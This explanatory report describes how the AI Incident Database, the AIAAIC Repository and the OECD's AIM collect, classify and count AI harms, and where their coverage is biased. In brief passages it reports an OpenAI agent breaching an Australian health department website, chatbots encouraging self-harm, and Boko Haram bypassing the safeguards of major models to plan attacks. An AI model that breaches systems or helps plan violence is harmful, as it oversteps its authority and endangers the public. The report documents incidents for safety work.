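# Public AI incident databases and the flow of safety information across borders

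## What are the public AI incident databases, and how do they collect their records?

An AI incident database collects records of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Three are broad in scope and free to read. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") are civil-society projects. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AIID. Charlie Pownall started the AIAAIC Repository in 2019 and runs it from the United Kingdom. The third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), belongs to an intergovernmental body, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Software compiles AIM's records from the news, while people write the records in the other two.

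AI incident databases are modeled on aviation's safety records. An aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an aviation incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. Investigators archive both, so that designers can learn from the fires that hurt nobody. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the database's founders partly credit this record-keeping.

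A second model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system in computer security, which gives every publicly disclosed software flaw its own identifier so that vendors, researchers and government agencies can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The AIID numbers its incidents for the same reason. CVE held more than 141,000 entries when the AIID opened, according to the AIID's launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*.

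Neither model could give the AIID a law requiring anyone to report incidents. American law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but nothing similar existed for AI when the database started. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists reporting duties that now exist under the EU's AI Act and a Californian law, and one that will follow in New York in 2027, but none of these requires anyone to publish the reports. The public databases therefore still depend on what journalists, courts and companies choose to make public. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes its contents as "public incidents", a much smaller set than the incidents the industry knows about.

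### How the AIID began

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He recalled on the database's site eight years later that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. He also thinks the wider effort has probably reached an impasse. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from industry, universities, civil society and the media, paid for the early development and launched the database publicly in November 2020.

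The first records came from lists that individuals already kept. Two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, supplied links. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, searched Google for keywords taken from those links, opened the promising results on the first three pages and kept those with good information about a real event. Yoon left out hypothetical cases and those that had caused no real harm. Pownall also contributed his list, so the two civil-society databases share some of their origins.

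McGregor wrote the launch announcement mainly for people who build and sell AI products. He imagines, for example, a risk officer at a social network that is about to add automatic translation. The officer would search for "translate" and find incident 72, in which software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and police arrested the user. The officer could not fix machine translation, but could make sure the site labelled translations.

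The Partnership's funding ended in 2021. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor and others had founded to look after the database, took over in 2022. McGregor is now its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is the lead editor.

### From a news article to a record

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules. One of its examples is a local news story about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance. To submit that story, a reader would fill in a web form with the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text. She could also propose a date for the event and, if she knew the database already covered it, enter the number of the existing incident. She would not have to give her name.

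An editor then checks the submission against the AIID's definition of an incident: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. In practice, the editor asks whether a specific event took place, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether harm followed or nearly followed, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. For causation, the editor applies a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only or main cause.

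The threshold for harm is low enough that an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people does not unless someone suffers a consequence beyond the annoyance. If the article had only warned that robotaxis might one day obstruct ambulances, the editor would have filed it as an "issue", the AIID's category for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light.

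Because the obstruction happened, the editor searches the existing records. If the database already has the event, the editor adds the article to that incident as another report. If the event is new but involves the same system as an earlier incident, with a similar cause and similar harm, the editor may record it as a "variant" of that incident. Otherwise the editor opens a new incident with its own number. When a regulator later investigates the obstruction, the editor adds the notice to the same record, which would also include any lawsuit, recall or apology. Without this grouping, the number of incidents would grow with the amount of press coverage each event received.

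For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then tags the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the system itself. The editor records the date of the event, using the article's publication date only as a last resort. Titles include words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" when the facts are disputed, because the AIID records public allegations and does not rule on them. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors can reclassify or remove the record. This process is much less thorough than an air-crash investigation, in which experts can examine the flight data.

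### The hard editorial choices

The robotaxi is an easy case. In 2025, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, looking for those that were hard to handle with their method.

Some events have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm outlasted the accusations, since many children went into foster care. Editors could count this as one incident or as one per family. The AIID records it as a single incident, number 101, so a scandal that brought down a government adds as much to the total as one blocked ambulance. Disinformation campaigns pose the same problem. For these, the 2026 guide lets editors keep one record for the campaign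 and another for a notable episode within it, provided each record is useful by itself.

Repeated failures are also hard to record. A translation tool or chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in the same way. The variant category is meant to group such cases, but it works only if the sources describe each event separately, and often they do not. Paeth and colleagues cite an American investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covered more than a dozen fatal accidents with too little detail to tell them apart.

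Harm to society at large is even harder to classify. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The editors admitted the case even though no single viewer was clearly worse off, reasoning that a system can damage public life without injuring anyone in particular. Under the stricter 2026 guide, a study that reports only a statistical pattern, with no identifiable events, counts as an issue rather than an incident, so it is unclear whether incident 348 would be admitted today.

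The last difficulty is missing knowledge, which affects every reporting scheme, including compulsory ones. Paeth and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely know which version of a model was running or how its operator had configured it. The developer may not know either, if customers adapted the system or nobody kept the logs. The but-for test adds uncertainty because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues' answer is to record the doubt openly. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, a scheme for classifying the technical causes of AIID incidents, annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage they relied on. This is sensible, though annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents at the time, about a quarter of the database.

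### How big the AIID is, and who fills it

In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the other 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors send in an article when they happen to read about an incident. Some set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to find cases outside the English-language press.

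Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 further incidents from May to July, which brings the total to roughly 1,600 by August. (The latest incident is number 1618, but editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates, so the numbering is not an exact count.) Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, for November 2025 to January 2026, lists 108. The increase may reflect more harm, more coverage or more editing.

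Of the 123 names listed, one, Atherton, accounts for more than half of the AI Incident Database's reports and more than half of its incidents. The leaderboard on the database's *About* page, in a copy from July 2026, credits him with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that he had submitted only 23% of the incidents published by May 2024. He and McGregor are the only two people the database lists as incident editors. Relying so heavily on one person probably makes the records more consistent, but it also makes the intake depend on how much he has time to read.

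### The AIAAIC Repository

Pownall began his collection in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later opened it to the public, according to the OECD catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*. He presents it as independent of government and industry. Its origin helps explain its scope, since a controversy can damage a company's reputation even if nobody was hurt.

The fullest outside account is *When Artificial Intelligence Fails*, by Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023), who interviewed Pownall. It describes four types of entry. An "incident" is a sudden event that becomes public and causes, or can lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. An "issue" is a publicly raised concern without such an event. A "system" entry covers a technology and how its owners govern it, and a "data" entry covers a dataset that has proved inaccurate, biased or intrusive. Ordinary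 algorithms and automation are included as well as AI. Entries from 2024 include Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train its Firefly image generator, and scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene judged that the journals case would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and that whether the Adobe case counted would depend on whose definition was used.

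Anyone can submit a case to AIAAIC through its online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, but must give a real name and an email address, which the editors promise to keep confidential. They are especially interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. They also look for cases themselves using Google Alerts, news feeds and newsletters. The team detects, assesses, classifies and summarises a case, and Pownall, the managing editor, approves the entry before it goes online. Doubtful cases wait on a pending page. Pownall also handles complaints and publishes his decisions.

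Pownall's rule on sources is stricter than the AIID's. As of 2023, a case needed coverage in mainstream, trusted media such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, and coverage in the technical press alone was not enough. The AIID's editors prefer primary documents such as court filings, but will accept a first-hand social-media post when no other direct evidence exists. Pownall's rule should keep out more hoaxes, but it also excludes harm that no major outlet reported.

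The AIAAIC repository is a public Google Sheet with web pages built around it. Its columns include each system's country, sector, developer, operator, technology and purpose, the event that prompted the media coverage, and any transparency problems. Only "premium" members can see the columns on actual impacts. They pay nothing but must supply some information about themselves. The AIID releases its whole database as a weekly download. Agarwal and Nene compared the two and found only six shared fields. Only AIAAIC recorded countries and sectors, and only the AIID recorded who was harmed, so anyone wanting to merge the databases would have to go back to the underlying articles.

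AIAAIC is privately funded and run on a non-profit basis. Rodrigues and colleagues counted almost 1,200 entries, drawn from more than 8,100 reports, in November 2023, while Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in May 2024. The repository may not have shrunk, since the first figure seems to cover all four types of entry, not just incidents. Both counts are too old to show how large or active the repository is in late 2026.

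### A near miss under two definitions

One of the AIID's own examples is a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, before anyone is hurt. The AIID counts this as an incident because harm was close and only an outside intervention prevented it. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. It would therefore call the robot example a "hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. One OECD entry is classified as a hazard because, according to its published explanation, the danger was plausible but no harm had yet occurred.

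If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the AIID would usually leave the event out because a built-in safeguard worked. The OECD's wording has no such exception, so the event could arguably still count as a hazard.

The AIID uses "incident" as aviation does, so a fire put out in time counts as one. The OECD's "incident" is closer to aviation's "accident". Paeth and colleagues plan to align the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but that would not settle the case of the robot, because the AIID files near misses under incidents. Anyone comparing the two incident totals has to remove the near misses from the AIID's total first.

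### Who pays for the AIID

After the Partnership on AI, the AI Incident Database was funded mostly by grants. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database. In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes, became a partner (AI Incident Database, *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*, 2024). The database's *About* page now lists four engineers from its first staff list as affiliated with the institute.

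Costs then rose. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reported that the site had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that in November alone it sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. McGregor does not think philanthropy suits routine maintenance, and he has turned to firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. In January 2026 the Collaborative announced a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by Trustible, which makes AI governance software. Sponsors get early and guaranteed access to incident data, joint branding and "direct input into the development of the database". Trustible is also building the data into its own product (Trustible, 2026).

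These sponsors have little reason to want incidents hidden, since a fuller record of AI failures helps them sell their services. In that respect they are safer sponsors than the developers who appear throughout the records. They are more likely to influence which incidents get priority. A compliance vendor's customers are companies that use AI, and they will care more about a chatbot that exposes its operator to a lawsuit than about a welfare algorithm in a country where they do no business. Some of those customers may also appear in the database as deployers. McGregor did not specify whether "direct input" covers editorial rules, such as what counts as harm, or only software and features. The Collaborative's three voting directors could specify this in writing. Outsiders could also use the weekly downloads to compare the incidents editors accepted before and after the sponsors arrived.

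## How does the OECD turn news reports into incident records?

The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started AIM, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, to give policymakers evidence in near real time. AIM's records begin with Event Registry, a commercial service that monitors the world's news and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the method used since November 2024, which runs once a day and includes no human review of the records.

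### From article to record

Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day. At AIM's launch, the OECD put the figure at over a million stories a day. An older OECD technical note, *Event Registry data*, describes the 150,000 as English-language articles, which may explain the difference. Event Registry tags each event with concepts, and AIM retrieves the roughly 1,000 events a day that have an AI tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".

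The OECD uses two OpenAI language models to sort news events. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, uses Event Registry's summary of each event to discard those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. GPT-4o then classifies the remaining events as incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) or unrelated.

A summary can mislead, so the models next classify each article separately, based on its content, and AIM gives the event the most common label. Suppose GPT-4o has labelled an event an incident because the summary mentions patients harmed by a hospital's diagnostic software. The event has three articles. The models label one an incident because it reports that a patient was hurt, and label the other two hazards because they report only that the software could have hurt someone. AIM then changes the event's label to hazard. If the models had labelled none of the articles an incident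 or a hazard, AIM would have dropped the event as unrelated.

This rule corrects a bad summary, but it counts every article equally. In the hospital example, the article about the injured patient might be the only one whose reporter had seen the medical file. Newspapers also reprint and rewrite each other's stories, so one news agency report can be counted many times.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then writes the record's title and summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which AIM picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The model does this once, when AIM adds the record, so the summary stays the same even if the facts later change.

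AIM also checks whether it already has a record of the event. Software converts the new summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then selects the ten existing records whose embeddings are closest by cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction. If o3-mini finds that one of the ten matches, AIM groups the two events. Otherwise, it opens a new record.

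The methodology page is probably out of date in places. It lists three labels, but explanations on the live site also refer to "Complementary Information", for news about responses to AI risk, and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has evidently revised the classifier since writing the page, and may also have replaced the models, which were already old by late 2026.

### A story that comes back after a month

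AIM collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage, and warns that AIM is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event.

If a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on 2 March, articles from the next four days would join one record. If the patient's family sued the operator on 7 April and newspapers covered the story again, Event Registry would group the new articles into a new event, and the models would label it an incident because the articles describe harm that has happened. Only the similarity check could then prevent a duplicate, and it would have to match a summary about a lawsuit with one about a blocked road. If it failed, AIM would have one incident in March and another in April, and a settlement in the autumn could add a third. An AIID editor would have attached all the articles to one incident.

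AIM can record an old harm as a new incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website. On 10 November, the prime minister announced an AI regulator in response, and AIM added a record with that date. It labelled the record an incident because the breach had already caused harm. If AIM also has a record from the time of the breach, it has counted the same harm twice.

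Mengesha and colleagues expect the window to have a real effect on AIM's totals, because articles about an incident often appear months or years later. The effect is probably uneven, because harm that leads to litigation gets another chance of being counted at every court date, unlike harm that newspapers cover only once.

### Why AIM is so much bigger than the AIID

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 records in AIM, about ten times the AIID's total. Of these, 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The AIID leaves most hazards out of its incident count, which explains part of the difference, but AIM's incidents alone outnumber the AIID's by six to one.

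Much of the remaining difference between the two databases comes from how they find their material. AIM searches the news every day, while the AIID relies on volunteers and two editors. The AIID added 109 incidents between February and April, including some older events it had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). AIM now adds that many records in about four days.

The OECD's methodology page gives AIM's daily average as about 10 new records in one place and about 30 in another. Both figures already appeared in a September 2025 copy of the page. The running total on the site supports the higher one. It rose from about 18,935 records on 12 November 2026 to 19,438 by 28 November and 19,660 on 6 December, an increase of 725 in 24 days, or about 30 a day. Growth since the spring has averaged between 20 and 25 a day. Some of that growth may come from older events, which the OECD is still reprocessing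 with the new method, but 10 a day looks like an old average that nobody removed.

Duplicates also account for some of the gap, as do articles about a pattern of harm rather than a particular event, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives. They searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. For 2025, AIM, the larger database, returned 77 matches and the AIID returned 12. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives from AIM's results, only three individual cases remained, compared with six among the AIID's 12 matches. AIM may have held others, because the researchers first narrowed its records with the site's filters, which depend on fields that a model filled in.

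Mengesha and colleagues still regard the databases' counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported that some double counting will not push the total above the true number. This is plausible for AI harm as a whole, but less so for a narrow category that the press covers heavily, such as fatal robotaxi crashes, where most cases may already be public.

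### What the models get wrong

In May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering regular official talks on the risks of AI, including crises set off by autonomous weapons. AIM recorded the news as a hazard, under the title *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026). The model's published explanation is that no harm had occurred but there was a credible risk of it. The risk may be real, but the event was an attempt to reduce it, and recording it as a hazard makes the world look more dangerous to anyone counting hazards.

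The vote was also close, with the models labelling 17 of the record's first 33 articles as hazards and 16 as Complementary Information. They labelled the *Journal*'s own article a hazard, but put the Indian newspaper *Mint*'s version, which had virtually the same headline, under Complementary Information. Many of the other articles also relayed the *Journal*'s report, so the models were mostly classifying one story repeatedly rather than independent accounts.

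AIM made another hazard record from the same diplomacy when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described negotiations on keeping AI out of the hands of cyberattackers. The summary in the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* misspells his name as "Bisent". More serious errors are harder to spot. For example, a record from late November 2026 describes a surge in South Korean data breaches in "the first ten months of 2023", probably because the model supplied the wrong year.

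Six of the twenty newest records on the front page on 6 December concerned, at least in part, the fear that AI could break encryption. Two of those six described the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000, so the similarity check had missed an obvious duplicate. It had also wrongly combined Samsung's plans for a humanoid robot, a Chinese proposal on emotional attachment to robots and a Chinese company's military robots into a single hazard. The page also listed warnings from Bill Gates and the head of MI6 as hazards. The OECD's definition allows this because a hazard can be a "circumstance" as well as an event, and almost any warning about AI describes a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm.

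The incident label is not reliable either. In Taiwan, a fraudster used AI-generated pictures to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and police stopped the payment. AIM labelled this an incident, although it explained that the harm had been "narrowly averted". Under the OECD's definition, it should probably have been a hazard, though the AIID would have counted it as an incident.

It is hard to say how common such mistakes are, because the current methodology page gives no accuracy figures for the language models. The OECD did publish test results for the classifier that AIM used before November 2024, which was trained on 766 examples of AI incidents and 996 similar examples that were not incidents. About 89% of the examples it flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the real ones. It correctly identified the type of harm, such as physical or financial, only 57% of the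 time.

Even a low error rate would matter because so few AI stories describe an incident or hazard. If 980 of a day's 1,000 events were irrelevant and the models wrongly accepted 1% of those, they would add about ten false records, about a third of that day's intake.

### What automation gains

AIM lists incidents quickly. Its front page showed an exam-cheating case in South Korea and a copyright dispute over Vietnamese dress designs within about a day of their listed dates. Volunteers running a database might take months to find either case, or might never find them.

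AIM's consistency is more mixed, as the two versions of the *Journal* article show. But it applies one set of definitions and fields to everything, so users can filter records by country, industry or type of harm. When the OECD changes its method, it can also run old events through the new one, which would take human editors years. Until it finishes doing so, comparing records from before and after November 2024 is risky, because the old classifier used a broader definition that included AI systems merely deviating from expected performance.

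AIM's most useful feature may be the reasons it publishes for the label on each record and on each article within it, which let a careful reader spot many of its mistakes. Checking in bulk is harder than with the AIID because AIM lets users export only 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to combine several exports.

### Trends in coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) uses AIM's records to study how press attention moves between risks. It sorts the records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes' shares grew, some shrank, and other themes drew attention intermittently.

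Shares are a sensible choice because they remove the effect of overall growth in coverage, but a shrinking share does not mean that a risk is receding. If a theme accounts for 20 of 100 records one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share halves even though its number of records rises by half.

At the AAAI conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in AIM as a whole was rising, but that their share of all AI news events was stable. By December, the OECD reported on AIM's front page that this share had fallen. The share could fall without AI becoming any safer if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' profits and products.

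The OECD largely acknowledges these limits. It calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor" and describes press reports as a useful starting point, accepting that they probably cover only a subset of incidents and hazards. The trends paper's abstract goes a little further and presents media reports as a source of insight into the frequency of harm. Shares of coverage are weak evidence of that frequency, but much better evidence of which risks worry the press and perhaps the politicians who read it.

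### Disclaimers and planned sources

The OECD does not independently verify the news reports in AIM or guarantee that they are accurate or complete. Including an article does not mean the OECD endorses it, and the OECD asks readers not to report the site's contents as the official views of the organisation or its member countries. These warnings mostly concern errors by news outlets. Readers get little warning about mistakes added by AIM's own models beyond the tag "AI generated" after each summary and explanation.

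Better sources might help. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, and to let people submit incidents directly using its common reporting framework, a standard list of fields for describing an incident. At the launch, it already hoped that AIM would eventually pool standardised reports from around the world. Progress seems slow, since the methodology page described the submission process as "currently being developed" in September 2025 and still did in December 2026.

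Court rulings would be especially valuable because a judge has tested the evidence, which a reporter on deadline usually hasn't done. But rulings often come years after the harm. To use them well, the OECD would have to attach each one to the original record, which AIM's four-day window currently makes difficult.

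## Whose incidents do the databases miss?

The AIID's volunteers and AIM's software both start from published news, and critics say this skews the records towards English-speaking and Western countries. Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, largely agree, and say that databases that rely on news favour sudden, dramatic events with English-language coverage over harm that builds slowly or is spread thinly across many people.

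A country can appear rarely in a database because its people use AI less and fewer incidents occur there. It can also appear rarely because its press does not report incidents, or because the database misses the stories the press publishes. Only the last two causes produce coverage bias, a systematic difference between the incidents that occur and those a database records. Editors can search harder for missed stories, but they can do little about harm that no journalist covered.

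### How a harm becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and make a record that survives. That record has to reach somebody who discloses it. The database then has to capture the report, and the event has to fall within the database's scope.

In spring 2026, a wolf named Neukgu escaped from a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. According to the police account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1484*, a 40-year-old man used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a street photograph and posted it in his company's group chat. The authorities put the picture in their alerts and moved search teams because of it. The disruption was easy to detect, and police traced the man through security cameras and records of his AI use. The story was local to South Korea, but it was also strange, sudden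 and plainly about AI. It became public and fitted both databases' definitions, so the OECD's AIM lists it too.

As an example of a harm that would probably go unrecorded, Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. A woman who is refused a loan doesn't know that her neighbours were refused too. If she suspects unfairness, she will probably blame the bank, which may not have kept the reasons for her score and would gain nothing by publishing them. A local newspaper might run the story without anyone submitting it to the AIID. Even statistical proof of the pattern would count only as an "issue" under the AIID's 2026 guide. Eventually the bank replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

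Losses compound across the six stages. The hypothetical figures below are for 1,000 harms in a country where 80% pass each stage and another 1,000 in a country where 50% do.

| Harms remaining after | 80% pass each stage | 50% pass each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 800 | 500 |
| Attribution | 640 | 250 |
| Recording | 512 | 125 |
| Disclosure | 410 | 63 |
| Capture | 328 | 31 |
| Scope | 262 | 16 |

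The database ends up with 262 harms from the first country and 16 from the second, although both started with the same number. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, which surely vary from stage to stage, but the example shows how moderate disadvantages at each stage can combine to keep almost all of a country's harms out of the database. It also shows why fixing one stage helps less than one might hope. If the database captured every disclosed report from the second country, that country's total would rise only from 16 to 31.

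### Africa's share of the records

The most specific figures on under-recording concern Africa. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of the incidents in AIM and 4.2% of those in the AIID. The continent has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Most of the African records concerned deepfakes, scams, fraud and other harms involving information.

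These percentages are approximate, and Iradukunda does not explain how she assigned incidents to countries. Her method matters for the AIID, which had no country field when Agarwal and Nene compared it with AIAAIC in 2024. A scam with its perpetrator in one country and its victim in another could count toward either country's total.

AIM probably has more African records than the AIID, even though its percentage is lower. The AIID held about 1,600 incidents by August, so 4.2% would be 60 or so. AIM's total is much larger, so its 1.3% probably comes to between 100 and 200 records, depending on whether Iradukunda counted hazards. Some of those will be duplicates.

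Iradukunda calls the gap structural rather than the databases' fault, because a database of public reports cannot include harm that never becomes public, and few people in Africa monitor AI harm. She points out that the AIID's editors already scan African news outlets and fact-checking services. She proposes funding local monitoring by researchers, journalists, civil society and governments.

The invented figures above support her remedy. Local monitors would work mainly on detection, attribution and recording. If they raised the pass rate at each of those stages from 50% to 80%, the second country's total would rise from 16 to 64, twice the total that perfect capture could achieve.

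Her defence of the databases is less convincing. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on largely overlapping sources. If unreported harm explained the whole gap, Africa's share should therefore be similar in both, but it is three times higher in the AIID. Part of the difference may come from the editors' scanning, which would mean that a database can improve its coverage. The editors' use of fact-checkers may also help explain why deepfakes and scams dominate the African records. Iradukunda argues that such harms are easier to discover, but exposing fakes is also part of a fact-checker's job. An editor who searched African court records might find more wrongful arrests or loan refusals.

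The rest of AIM's difference may come from its inclusion of hazards as well as incidents. On 6 December, 11 of the 20 newest records in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* concerned the United States or the United Kingdom, but ten of those 11 were hazards, mostly warnings and market fears about AI breaking encryption. Of the eight records of actual incidents, only one was American, six came from South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam, Hungary, China and Brazil, and one concerned the EU. An unusual week of news about encryption probably exaggerated the contrast. Even so, 17 of the newest records in late April included four from the United States and the United Kingdom combined, four from China and three from Türkiye.

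"Western" therefore doesn't describe AIM's current intake well, at least on those days. Neither list contained any African records, and there were none among 17 of the newest records in a November copy of the page. At a 1.3% share, one would expect fewer than one African record among those 54.

African cases missing from the databases can also matter elsewhere. Iradukunda cites a July 2026 report that the militant group Boko Haram had bypassed the safeguards of several leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to plan attacks and design weapons. The same models are available almost everywhere, so others can probably exploit a weakness that one group finds in the Lake Chad Basin.

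### What the AIID can read

Until August 2022, every report in the AIID was in English. McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, then announced that it would accept reports in 133 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The site would tag each report with its original language and machine-translate it into the interface languages, which were then English and Spanish. McGregor and Varela argued that a system built in one country and used in another would fail in ways its makers had not foreseen, and that everyone needed to learn from those failures.

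In their tests between Spanish and English, they found the machine translations understandable but awkward and inconsistent, and they expected worse from languages with less training data. As a warning, they showed how Google's translation app had turned the title of a book by a former South Korean culture minister into an obscenity. They therefore decided to label machine translations, link to the original text and let readers correct mistakes.

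Almost three years later, reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) still came "almost exclusively" from English-language media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which used a March 2025 download containing 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The paper mentions this as a limitation of its data but gives no count. The AIID tags reports by language and publishes weekly downloads, so someone could produce a count fairly easily, and it would be more useful than another general criticism of the reliance on English.

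A database that accepts reports in a language may not receive any. Someone who reads Hausa has to know that the AIID exists and take the trouble to submit an article in Hausa. Some contributors use Google Translate to look for foreign cases, but they have to know what to search for.

Translation also makes existing records available to more readers, but it does less to help collect new ones. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 884*, for example, gives Japanese readers a machine-translated account of a Moscow organisation's alleged interference in an American election, but it doesn't add any Japanese incidents to the database.

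The interests of a few contributors also affect which incidents are recorded. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving American police forces' use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected that the number partly reflected the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor described searching for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. At AIAAIC, Pownall's rule on mainstream media probably favours countries with internationally known newspapers.

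### Which languages AIM reads

The OECD does not say which languages AIM covers. In September 2026, AIM's search page listed only Arabic, English, French and German. AIM may collect articles only in those four languages, or it may also collect articles in languages that users cannot filter by.

The records suggest a filter. A December entry on insider trading quotes the Chinese slang term 老鼠仓, and one about a copyright dispute in Ho Chi Minh City spells the names with full Vietnamese accents. In November, the OECD listed a Bulgarian ombudsman's objections to automated disability reviews and a WhatsApp scam in the Turkish province of Kocaeli, both rather local for the international press. AIM's supplier, Event Registry, has the material, since its *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights* advertises news in more than 60 languages. But many countries have English-language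 newspapers and news agencies that could have carried these stories, and an English article can quote a Chinese term. Only the OECD can settle the question, which it could do by publishing a list of languages on its methodology page.

AIM very probably processed only English articles before November 2024. The OECD described its input that way at the time, and its classifier used RoBERTa, a language model trained on English text. Reprocessing the old records cannot add Portuguese or Swahili stories that the old system never retrieved, so English articles may still account for a larger share of AIM's older records than of its newer ones.

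AIM ranks news outlets within their own countries, which the OECD says gives fair geographical representation. This could let a Kenyan newspaper supply the details of a Kenyan incident. But AIM ranks the articles only after it has accepted the event, so the ranking cannot add an incident that Event Registry missed.

### What a low count can mean

It is tempting to set Africa's 1.3% of AIM against its share of the world's population and call the difference bias. That comparison assumes that people everywhere use AI equally and that it harms them equally often. The number of records from a country is really a product:

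records = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

Exposure is how much people use AI, or how often others use it on them, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. Suppose a database has 100 records from country A and 20 from country B, and that the countries have equal populations. (All the numbers here are invented.) A has 100 million users and 10 harms per million users, so 1,000 harms, of which the database records 10%. Any of these would explain B's 20 records:

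| Country B | Users | Harms per million users | Harms | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less use | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 10% |
| Safer use | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 10% |
| Coverage bias | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 2% |

The count alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Figures on use would help, but Mengesha and colleagues found that for most kinds of AI harm, such figures either don't exist or aren't public.

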